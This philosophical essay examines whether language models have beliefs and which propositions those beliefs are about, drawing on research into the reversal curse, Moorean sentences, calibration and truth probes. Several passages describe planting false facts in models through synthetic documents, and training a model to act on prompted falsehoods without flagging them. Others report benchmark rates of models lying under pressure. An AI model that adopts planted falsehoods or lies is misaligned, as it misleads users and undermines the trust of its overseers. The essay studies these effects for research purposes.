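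A model that answers in both directions may still have learned two separate things. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studies a training method that shows a model a sentence with a word blanked out, followed by the complete sentence. Gemma-3 4B, trained this way, correctly answered 45.0 per cent of reversed questions about fictional celebrities. The score fell to zero when the researchers never blanked out the name that the reversed question asks for. The method seems to work because it trains the model to predict that name from the rest of the sentence, and so teaches the second direction as well as the first.

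Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's activations just before it answered a question with those just before it answered the reverse question. The two sets of activations were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't distinguish pairs made up of a fact and its reverse from pairs of unrelated facts. They conclude that the model stores the two directions as separate entries. I find the result with the blanked-out names more convincing. In this comparison, the model is about to produce a different name in each case, so its activations could differ greatly even if both answers came from one entry.

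### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

People use new facts in many situations that have little to do with how they learned them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do the same. The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, weight editing with AlphaEdit, and synthetic document fine-tuning. In the third method, a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

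They measured three things:

- **Generality.** If the false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** They told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the false fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns.
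- **Internal representation.** They used probes to test whether the model's activations for the false fact resembled those for true statements.

Prompts and synthetic documents both led the model to use most of the false facts in related tasks, while AlphaEdit largely failed to do so. Only the facts from documents usually survived the challenges, and they also survived longer reasoning in a second model, Qwen 3 32B. Training on documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Asking only one kind of question would therefore have given the wrong impression of what the model accepted.

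A standard probe classified most facts implanted through prompts and synthetic documents as true, and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained a probe to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The model may have believed even the falsehoods that the probe detected. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up on traces of these.

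Answers to direct questions are weak evidence of transfer here, because the training documents already stated each fact in many ways. The code for the smart oven is better evidence because it differs so much from those documents. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of a single text. A model seems to learn a fact more deeply when the documents present it in different settings than when they only reword it.

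### Facts given in the prompt

Models reverse a fact much more easily when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that models can infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B". *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models did better on reversals and simple syllogisms when the facts were in the prompt than when the models were fine-tuned on them, although the advantage was smaller when the facts consisted of nonsense words. In the RippleEdits tests, starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact also worked better overall than changing the model's weights.

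This fits Chalmers's suggestion that a neural network's standing beliefs would be in its weights and its active judgments in its activations. When the fact is in the prompt, the model is processing both names and can go from either one to the other. When the fact is in the weights, the model has to retrieve it, and a question may not contain the name that would trigger retrieval. The reversal curse is therefore compatible with models being able to understand that the two sentences are equivalent.

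But a model can use a fact from the prompt without believing it. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, models often abandoned such facts when challenged. The models may have treated the facts as suppositions, since the word "imagine" normally introduces one. If so, they represented the right content but had an attitude to it other than belief.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to change that attitude. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, putting each fact in a tagged section of the prompt before the document about it. Then they put new false facts in the same place and counted how often the model acted on a fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training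 on 10,000. The original model often acted on the false facts too, but it almost always mentioned that they came from the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for traces of words such as "false" and "wrong" in the models' middle layers. When the prompt contained a false fact, these traces were common in the original model but not in the retrained one. The training thus made the model treat prompted facts more like its own knowledge, though it still dropped them when challenged more often than models that had learned a single false fact from documents.

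### Two contents, poor retrieval or a verbal habit?

People also fail to carry a fact over from one name to another, and we explain the failure in different ways. Suppose Ben reads that Mary Ann Evans was an editor at the *Westminster Review*. A year later, someone asks him what George Eliot did before she wrote novels, and he can't say.

If Ben doesn't know that George Eliot was Evans's pen name, he is like O'Leary with his two names for Venus, and a Fregean would say that he believes one thought and not the other. If he knows about the pen name and says "Of course, the *Westminster Review*!" as soon as someone mentions Evans, we would say that he believed it all along but couldn't recall it. If he memorised the sentence for a quiz without knowing what the *Westminster Review* was, he has learned little more than a string of words.

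There is good evidence that language models can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it in the original article. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. But without reasoning first, they couldn't reliably answer direct and reversed questions about 25 to 33 per cent of the facts. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly.

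Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. If a model has stored that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, it may still fail to answer "Oasis" when asked which band played its first gig there. Given a list of bands, however, it can check where each one first played, and it needs only that one stored fact to pick Oasis. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model generate candidates and check them.

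The reversal curse is poor evidence that a fact and its reverse have different contents for a model, because the model in Berglund and colleagues' experiment may have learned one content that it could retrieve only when given the words that came first in training. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the model learned only a verbal habit, since the questions tested only whether it produced words it had learned to produce. Slocum and colleagues' results are harder to explain as a habit, because their models used the implanted facts to write code and estimate costs.

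If a model already answers correctly in both directions, it is harder to tell whether it has stored one content or two. We could test Ben by telling him that George Eliot never worked for a magazine and seeing whether he also changes his mind about Mary Ann Evans. Researchers could run a similar test on the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained, by replacing the composer of a piece in one direction only and then asking the reversed question about the original composer. If the model still names the piece, it has a separate entry for the reversed fact.

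## Can outputs alone show which proposition a model believes?

Researchers who can retrain a model can change one of its answers and see whether another changes too, but most people can only read what a model writes and watch what it does. When Ann describes her kitchen to a chatbot, it may tell her that her pipes are lead, say that it believes they are lead, put the probability at 0.8, or advise her to fit a filter. Each of these outputs is a different kind of evidence of a belief about her pipes.

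### Asserting, self-ascribing, estimating and acting

When a chatbot says "Your pipes are lead", it makes a claim about the pipes, which is false if they are copper. When it says "I believe that your pipes are lead", it makes a self-ascription, a report of its own belief. The truth of that report depends on whether the chatbot has the belief, not on what the pipes are made of. People also use "I believe" just to soften a claim, as in "I believe the shop shuts at six", and a model trained on their writing is likely to do the same. In that use, the phrase is weak evidence of the speaker's state of mind.

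A stated probability adds a degree of confidence to a claim, but the model may only be producing the kind of number that people write in such sentences. Advice is weaker evidence of belief because it also depends on goals. Suppose a filter costs €50 and would spare Ann harm worth €1,000 if her pipes are lead. It is worth buying if the probability of lead is above 5 per cent (50/1,000), so a chatbot that recommends it may well believe that the pipes are copper.

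### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves can be true at once, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, but nobody can sensibly assert the whole sentence. The usual explanation is that the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining when she asserts it, and then denies believing it. If this is right, the sentence shouldn't seem odd when the speaker isn't asserting it, for example when she is only reading it aloud.

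Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models judge Moorean sentences as people do. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They built three sentences from each of 200 propositions, such as that a side gate is closed. The Moorean sentence was "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". The other two ended in "but that's okay", which is coherent, and "but it isn't", which is a contradiction. The models had to say whether each sentence made sense if someone called Robin sincerely said it.

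Every model except Claude Haiku 5.5 in its reasoning mode ranked the sentences as people do, with the Moorean one between the other two. Each family of models accepted reworded versions no more often than the original, so the verdict didn't depend on one memorised wording. Zheng and colleagues then kept the Moorean sentence but changed the situation so that a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. The line is "The side gate is closed", and Robin says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". The table shows how many percentage points this added to the share of "yes" answers.

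| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The Moorean sentence, which Robin partly reads | +53 | +40 |
| The coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which isn't on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The models responded to whether Robin was asserting the first half, and not merely to the classroom setting.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the models reach these verdicts by thinking about the speaker. They relied on a standard theory of communication, on which a listener works out what situation would lead a speaker to choose certain words. If S(*u* | *s*) is the probability that a speaker in situation *s* says *u*, the listener's probability for *s* on hearing *u* should be

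L(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S(*u* | *s*).

So if a model holds that a speaker would never say *u* in some situation, it shouldn't, as a listener, accept that situation as a possible source of *u*. Many models did. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't. When asked what she might say, most models had her say that it isn't safe, and ruled out "It's safe, but I don't believe that it is". When asked where the Moorean sentence might have come from, many of the same models accepted this situation. With reasoning, each model family accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations that its models had ruled out as speakers, compared with 2 to 34 per cent without reasoning.

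The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about certain sentences. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but the mismatch between speaker and listener also supports their conclusion.

These results concern how models judge Robin's sentences, and a model could judge every one correctly and still be wrong whenever it says "I believe" about itself. The results also weaken the evidence we get from agreement between a model's assertions and its self-ascriptions, because the model may only be following a rule of good conversation. A model that has learned that "*p*, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd will tend to follow "Lead is poisonous" with "Yes, I believe that", whatever state it is in.

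### Radical interpretation

Philosophers have asked more generally how anyone could work out what another being believes. Donald Davidson called this task radical interpretation in 1973, and David Lewis restated it a year later. In Lewis's version, which Chalmers quotes, we know every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system, and from these we must work out what he believes, desires and means. Davidson allows the interpreter only facts about behaviour.

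A speaker accepts a sentence partly because of what it means to him and partly because of what he believes. If Karl says "Es regnet" under a blue sky, he may wrongly believe that it is raining, or the sentence may have nothing to do with rain. Davidson's solution is a principle of charity, by which the interpreter looks for the reading that makes Karl as consistent and as right about his surroundings as possible. If Karl mostly says "Es regnet" when it rains, the sentence probably means that it is raining, and he was mistaken when he said it under a blue sky.

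With a chatbot that writes English, the interpreter has a head start, at least if its words inherit their ordinary meanings. But the same kind of trade-off arises between what it believes and what it wants. Here are two explanations of why a model writes "Lead is poisonous":

- It believes that lead is poisonous, and it aims to say what is true.
- It believes that people write that lead is poisonous, and it aims to write what people write.

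An experimenter could try to tell the two explanations apart by asking the model about a popular misconception. If the model contradicts it, the second explanation seems to fail. But its defender can revise both the belief and the aim attributed to the model, and say that it aims to write what well-informed people write. In an essay on the psychology of language models, Wilder argues more generally that we can make sense of any behaviour if we may attribute beliefs and preferences as bizarre as we like. He concludes that an interpreter needs some standard of what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances. This standard plays the same role as Davidson's principle of charity.

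### Why several interpretations may fit

W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that even complete evidence about a speaker's behaviour would fit more than one translation of the speaker's words. In his example, a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. A linguist could translate this as "rabbit", but also as "undetached part of a rabbit", because whenever one is in view, so is the other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine concluded that no expression has just one correct translation, and Davidson's form of interpretation faces a similar problem.

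Philosophers have since found a recipe that produces rival interpretations of any language. Let *f* pair each thing with everything in the universe except that thing. Now reinterpret "lead" as a name for *f*(lead), and let "poisonous" apply to *f*(*x*) exactly when *x* is poisonous. Then

"Lead is poisonous" is true on the new reading ⇔ *f*(lead) is paired with something poisonous ⇔ lead is poisonous.

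If we treat all other words in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value, so we could not tell from any pattern of "yes" and "no" answers which of the two readings is right.

This kind of indeterminacy threatens the finer-grained Russellian theory of content but not the possible-worlds theory. The recipe works in every possible world, so on the possible-worlds theory the old and new readings assign the same proposition to each sentence. On the Russellian theory they assign different ones, because only one of the propositions has lead as a part.

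*On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) distinguishes indeterminacy of reference, which the recipe produces, from indeterminacy of truth, where two interpretations differ on whether what the speaker said is true. For example, Karl's remark might be a mistake about the weather on one interpretation and a correct remark about something else on the other. Everyone has to take indeterminacy of truth seriously, even those who individuate propositions coarsely.

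### Could there be a single log of a model's attitudes?

Chalmers hopes that researchers will one day build a thought log, a running list of an AI system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Such a list could never be complete, since a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. He therefore suggests limiting it to active or important attitudes.

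*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses Quine's problem to argue against this plan. If a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it, and several incompatible interpretations are equally good, there is no unique list to recover. The contents of the log would depend on the interpreter's earlier choices. According to the abstract, the two ways to avoid this problem are to give up the view that interpretation determines attitudes or to find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

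This is a good argument against a log compiled from behaviour alone. It works less clearly against Chalmers, who follows Lewis in counting internal facts as evidence. He also draws on theories that don't start from interpretation, such as the view that a state represents whatever it carries information about. But he concedes that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave many indeterminacies. So internal facts may rule out some propositions and still leave more than one.

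According to the philosopher Piers Rawling, Davidson held that there is no more to a belief than behaviour can reveal. On that view, if two interpretations fit everything a model would ever do, there is nothing further to know about which is right. For Lewis, however, an interpreter who has only behaviour may still be missing something.

### Propositions as a measuring scale

Davidson thought this kind of indeterminacy was harmless. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, but nobody concludes that its freezing point is indeterminate. According to *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011), several philosophers, including Davidson and Stalnaker, began to argue in the late 1970s and early 1980s that we use propositions to describe minds much as we use numbers to describe temperatures. A room at 20 degrees doesn't contain the number 20. Likewise,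 saying that Ann believes that lead is poisonous identifies a state of hers by its place in a system of propositions, but the state need not have parts that match the parts of the sentence.

On this view, more than one assignment of propositions can be correct, provided that we can convert one into another. Celsius and Fahrenheit meet this condition, because

*F* = 1.8 × *C* + 32.

Relations between temperatures that hold in both Celsius and Fahrenheit are real. For example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30 on either scale. Ratios differ between the two scales, so they reflect the choice of scale. Twenty degrees Celsius looks like twice ten, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 isn't twice 50.

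In this light, Quine's problem looks harmless, at least where the recipe with *f* produced it, because the recipe itself is the conversion rule. Two logs that differ only in this way match on which sentences a model accepts, which entries have the same content and which follow from which. The two explanations of why a model writes "Lead is poisonous", however, are rival hypotheses rather than two scales, because they lead to different predictions about what the model would write if it learned that people were wrong about lead. Coarse-grained and fine-grained logs are a third case. We could turn the fine log into the coarse one by merging entries, as we can round tenths of a degree to whole degrees, but we couldn't recover the fine log from the coarse one.

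Green (1999), in *Attitude ascription's affinity to measurement*, points out that if a believer's relation to a proposition is an artefact of the scale we chose, then so are belief and desire. Someone who uses the measurement analogy to defend a log of a model's beliefs may therefore have to accept that the division into beliefs and goals is also partly a matter of convention.

### One content, two contents or none

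A small invented example shows how far answers alone can take us. Suppose that a model says "yes" to wording A of a question about lead pipes in 90 per cent of samples, and to wording B in 40 per cent. At least three explanations fit:

- The model has one attitude to one content, but wording A makes it more inclined to agree.
- The wordings express two contents, and the model is confident of the first and doubtful of the second.
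- The model has no stable attitude, and each wording sets off its own habit of reply.

Two percentages can't decide between these, but a larger experiment can put the first explanation at risk. Suppose that we ask ten questions, each in the same five styles of wording. One style might be a plain question and another a polite request. If each question has one content, and each style has a constant effect, then for question *i* in style *j*

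log-odds of "yes" = *s*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ,

where *s*ᵢ is how strongly the model leans toward "yes" on that question and *b*ⱼ is the bias of the style. The log-odds of a rate *r* are log(*r* / (1 − *r*)), so 90 per cent gives 2.20 and 40 per cent gives −0.41.

The experiment yields 10 × 5 = 50 rates. The formula has ten strengths and five biases, but only 14 of these numbers are free, because adding 1 to every strength and subtracting 1 from every bias would leave the predicted rates the same. That leaves 50 − 14 = 36 independent ways for the formula to be wrong.

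In an example with two questions and two styles, the odds of a "yes" to the first question are 9 to 1 in style A and 2 to 3 in style B. Style A therefore multiplies the odds by 13.5 relative to style B, and it should do the same for every other question.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Is tap water from lead pipes unsafe? | 90% | 40% |
| Is old lead paint unsafe for children? | 70% | 15% (predicted) |

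The prediction comes from dividing the odds of 7 to 3 by 13.5. Because each of the other three rates is based on 100 samples, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 29 per cent. If the model outputs "yes" to the paint question in style B 65 per cent of the time, the formula has failed. The wordings may express different contents for one of the questions, or the model may have misread one of the wordings.

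If the formula fits all 50 rates, that is real evidence, because it needs only 14 numbers and could easily have failed. Unless restricted, the second and third explanations allow a separate number for each rate, so they would have fitted any result.

Even a perfect fit does not settle how finely to distinguish propositions. Suppose the ten questions are about Venus, which style A calls "Hesperus" and style B calls "Phosphorus". O'Leary thinks these are two bodies. He rarely gets up before dawn, when Phosphorus is visible, so he is less sure of everything he believes about Phosphorus. A Fregean would say that each question expresses a different thought in each style, and that O'Leary believes the Phosphorus thoughts less strongly. If the difference in log-odds is the same for all ten questions, his strength of belief for question *i* in style *j* is *s*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ. This is the one-content formula,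 so it gives the same rates. The fit therefore cannot show whether *b*ⱼ is a bias of wording or a difference in how strongly he believes distinct propositions.

We could also keep the same numbers but assign them to different propositions. The formula would fit equally well if we replaced "lead is poisonous" with any proposition that is true at the same possible worlds, or with the proposition that well-informed people write that lead is poisonous. It would even fit a verbal habit in which the model's inclination to say "yes" depended on how often certain words occur together in its training text, plus a general tendency to agree with polite questions.

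Smolin and Wilder explained 16 answers about a patient or a game with a single degree of belief. When they allowed the hidden state to consist of two numbers instead of one, they found no detectable improvement. One number is therefore enough to predict these answers, but it could be the degree of belief in any of several propositions about the patient or the game.

### Repeated questions and lying

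One way to add constraints is to ask about a belief's consequences as well as the belief itself. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this in *The MASK Benchmark* to measure how often models lie. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true, so they had to establish what a model believed before they could say it had lied.

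Each of Ren and colleagues' 1,500 examples starts from a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the poverty rate in the United States was above 5 per cent in 2020. They give the model a prompt that encourages it to deny the truth, for example by asking for a press statement. Separately, they ask the same neutral question three times. If the answer is yes or no, they add two questions about related details. Another language model then classifies each reply by the answer it gives to the original proposition. If the replies to the neutral questions conflict or show that the tested model doesn't know the answer, Ren and colleagues record "no belief" and don't count a lie.

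Among ten models from 2024 and early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0 per cent. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict in 86.4 per cent of them. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had lied. Its answer matched their label in 83.6 per cent of the cases they had classed as honest or lying.

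A model writing a press statement may resemble Frege's actor, who doesn't assert what he says on stage. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out obvious fiction and using situations where the text could mislead someone. The models' reports that they lied support treating the statements as assertions, though a model that has just contradicted a well-known fact could also infer that it lied by reading its own statement.

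Repeating a question gives less evidence about which proposition a model believes than asking related questions does. Asking the same question three times guards against a random slip but does not test other wordings. The related questions show that the answer has some connection with the model's other answers, as one would expect of a belief. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often. But the judge has to sort every reply into one of the answers to a proposition that the researchers wrote. If a model's contents were finer or coarser than theirs, the procedure would hide the difference, because it puts replies with different contents into the same category.

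### Stated probabilities and decisions

The philosopher Edward Elliott divides theories of how to measure degrees of belief into two families. Epistemic theories look at how beliefs relate to one another, and decision-theoretic theories look at how beliefs relate to desires. Tests on language models divide in much the same way.

One could compare what a model says it believes with how it bets. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were, then showed the models a prediction market's odds and asked them to bet. The models bet on the side their stated beliefs favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the other side more than half the time. Seeing the odds might have changed the models' beliefs, but this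 can't easily explain why they so often bet on the other side, because a model whose belief moved part of the way toward the market's odds would still bet on the same side, only less.

A mismatch of this kind could also mean that a model reports its beliefs on a distorted scale, like a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore use tests that don't assume what the model wants. In one conversation, they ask the model for the probability that a patient has a disease. In another, they ask it to diagnose the same patient with the disease, rule the disease out or decline to decide. If the stated probability is the model's belief, two things should follow.

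First, once we know the stated probability, knowing the model's decision should not help us predict whether the patient has the disease. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30 per cent for each of 300 patients and diagnoses the disease in 100 of them (the figures are invented). If 50 of those 100 have the disease, but only 40 of the other 200, then 90 of the 300 have it, and the stated probability is right on average. But the rate is 50 per cent among the diagnosed patients and 20 per cent among the rest, so the model must have used information in its decisions that its stated probability doesn't reflect.

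Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's decisions should shift consistently toward the actions that are better if the patient is ill.

Yamin and colleagues tried DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5 on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but the decision usually added little information to the stated probability. Including it reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 4.9 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15.2 per cent for Llama. On the second test, nine combinations clearly moved in a consistent direction, six were borderline and one moved the wrong way.

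Yamin and colleagues also prove a limit on what these tests can show. Apart from some technical conditions, a model passes both if and only if there could be a nearly rational decision maker who really holds the stated probability and behaves exactly as the model does. They say that passing is closer to failing to refute a report than to proving it, and that a sophisticated deceiver could also pass. The tests leave a similar gap about the content of the belief. A model whose credence was about what a doctor would write in the patient's file, rather than about the patient's heart, would make the same decisions wherever the file is right.

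Newer models look better on related measures. Smolin and Wilder, who tested two GPT-5.6 models, found that for the best models a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. For the strongest models, their formula also accurately predicted kinds of decision that they hadn't used to fit it. They suggest that weaker models' answers may reflect a common degree of belief but on different scales, since these models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice took the form of a bet.

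*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes pairs of choices that reveal such shifts. Paying 100 to prevent a possible loss of 400 is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 25 per cent. The same is true of paying 100 for insurance that would pay out 400. A model that pays in only one of these cases, on the same evidence, either isn't going by the stated costs or has no single credence that the loss will occur.

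### Coherent probabilities

Tests of the other family look only at how a model's probabilities fit together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model gives a house in Ann's town a 20 per cent chance of having lead pipes. It also says that half of the houses are old, that an old house has a 60 per cent chance and that a new one has a 10 per cent chance. These answers imply

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%,

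so they can't all be right. Yamin and colleagues ran a test of this form on their medical tasks and found that language models were usually much less coherent than a simple statistical program. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here. A believer can act sensibly on each of several probabilities that don't add up, as people do all the time.

A model can be right on average and still be incoherent. Matta, Naphade and Zou report in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that models gave logically easier questions lower confidence than harder ones 31 per cent of the time. Common methods for matching stated confidence to accuracy left these inconsistencies unchanged.

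Another check is whether a model's answers improve with new evidence. Pal and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had diabetes, then revealed more measurements and asked again. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis worse than the first. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability from the model's preference for "T" or "F" as its next token, so the method of measurement may explain some of the failure.

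Repeating a question can also change the answers. *From Drift to Coherence* has a model answer one multiple-choice question repeatedly, with each answer added to the text it reads. If the model is 70 per cent confident now, its average confidence after its next answer should still be 70 per cent, because its own answer gives it no new information. Instead, the probabilities drifted at first and settled only after enough repetitions. This is a good reason to ask each time in a fresh conversation, as the training study does. It asks for each probability five times, without mentioning decisions or payoffs, and averages the results.

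These tests give only indirect evidence about content, because the experimenter has to decide beforehand how the propositions are related. If the model treats "old house" in one question and "house built before 1950" in another as having different contents, its numbers may not add up even if it makes no arithmetic errors.

### In-between and fragmented belief

When a model answers one way in 90 per cent of samples and another way in the rest, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it believes the proposition. Chalmers suggests that where a model's verdict depends on the prompt, it makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this with Schwitzgebel's in-between belief, where someone has only some of the dispositions of a believer. On this reading, Ren and colleagues' label "no belief" is too coarse, because a model that gives the right answer two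 times out of three, and then advises people accordingly, is closer to believing that answer than one that answers at random.

Fragmented belief is a different explanation. Lewis wrote that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He had all three beliefs, but different ones guided him on different occasions, and he never put them together. This differs from half believing something, because each fragment is consistent and leads to definite actions, even though the fragments contradict each other.

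The two readings predict different behaviour for a model that agrees with wording A much more often than with wording B. An experimenter could put a neutral passage about Ann's pipes, written in style A or style B, before a fixed request for advice. The model never has to answer yes or no, so a bias toward agreeing with one style shouldn't matter.

| Reading | Advice after style A | Advice after style B |
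|---|---|---|
| One belief, with a wording bias | Usually to fit a filter | Usually to fit a filter |
| Fragmented belief | Usually to fit a filter | Usually that no filter is needed |
| In-between belief | Mixed | Mixed |

The experiment would need many passages, in case one of them contained a hint about the pipes. It would also have to treat the separate conversations as one believer, and some accounts of what the believer is reject this.

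We would also expect the pattern in the second row if the two styles expressed different contents, as a Fregean would say O'Leary's two names for Venus do. The experimenter could separate these cases by asking the model whether the two wordings could have different answers. O'Leary would say that questions using his two names could, but Lewis would have agreed at once that a street can't run both east to west and parallel to a railway that runs north to south. If a model says that the two wordings must have the same answer, but its advice still changes from one to the other, fragmentation is the better explanation. We would then expect the model to settle on one answer when given both wordings together, as Lewis did once he noticed the conflict.

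## Do different wordings lead to one internal state?

A model's answers can't show whether two wordings have the same content for it, but researchers can compare the activations that the wordings produce. "Lead is poisonous" and "Lead is toxic" will almost never produce identical activations, because a model has to keep track of the exact words to write a reply that fits them. If both wordings lead to one internal state, that state must be a part of the activations that is the same for both. Most researchers looking for such a part have looked for a feature that marks statements as true.

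### How to train and test a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through a model. They recorded the activations at the final full stop, where the activations can reflect the whole sentence, and trained a probe at every layer to tell true statements from false ones. The truth direction at each layer is the direction of that probe's weights.

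They then tested each probe on statements it hadn't seen, first of the same kind and then of other kinds, such as negated statements and sums. They scored the probes by AUROC, as Ahmad and colleagues did. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe always rates false statements above true ones.

The probe's input is the model's internal activations, not the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to using a brain scan to find out whether someone believes a claim. They also point out that a high score can be misleading, because researchers have to train the probe on settled facts. Such facts are also easy to check online and widely accepted by scientists, and the probe may have learned to detect either of these properties instead of truth.

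### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, before we treat it as a belief. They discuss rewording only under the coherence criterion, but the other three also have consequences for it.

| Criterion | What it requires | Consequence for two wordings of one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs | If the claim is true, both wordings should count as true |
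| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together logically and extend to compound sentences | Both wordings should get the same verdict, and their negations the opposite one |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across subjects | The same probe should work for both wordings |
| Use | The model relies on the state as it would on a belief | Changing the state should change what the model does with the claim in either wording |

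Their examples for coherence include "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". They want to measure belief about the state of the world that a sentence expresses rather than its wording, so their standard is coarse-grained. They would also be puzzled by a model with very different beliefs about "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", which are the same proposition only on the possible-worlds theory. A state that marked "Hesperus is bright" as true and "Phosphorus is bright" as false would also count as less coherent, although O'Leary could reasonably be in such a state.

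No single criterion is enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes only for accuracy, on statements without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Collin Burns and colleagues relied instead on coherence. Their method needs no labels because it looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, an early report of these tests on LLaMA 30B, found that both methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways".

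Coherence is too weak a test because truth isn't the only coherent property. The sentences that are true in a possible world where lead is harmless are also consistent with one another, and for every sentence, either it or its negation is among them. A method that checks only for coherence therefore can't distinguish being true from being true in that world.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria. They trained probes on the activations of whole layers and of single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one word to another. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence of use. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, so the models also showed uniformity. Results were only moderate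 for coherence, the criterion that bears most directly on rewording. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard theories, such as a minimal functionalism on which anything that plays the basic causal role of a belief is a belief.

The direction that best detects truth may not be the one that best changes it, which complicates tests of use. Suppose that true and false statements differ by 1, on average, in each of two coordinates. Within each group, the coordinates vary independently, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 1. The best probe divides each average difference by the variance, so it gives the noisier first coordinate a weight of 1/4 and the second a weight of 1. But to move a false statement to where true ones usually lie, we would change both coordinates equally.

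Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for changing the model's behaviour was closer to the difference in averages than the best probe's direction was. A model may still use the information a probe detects even if pushing along the probe's direction has little effect.

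### Why probes get negated statements backwards

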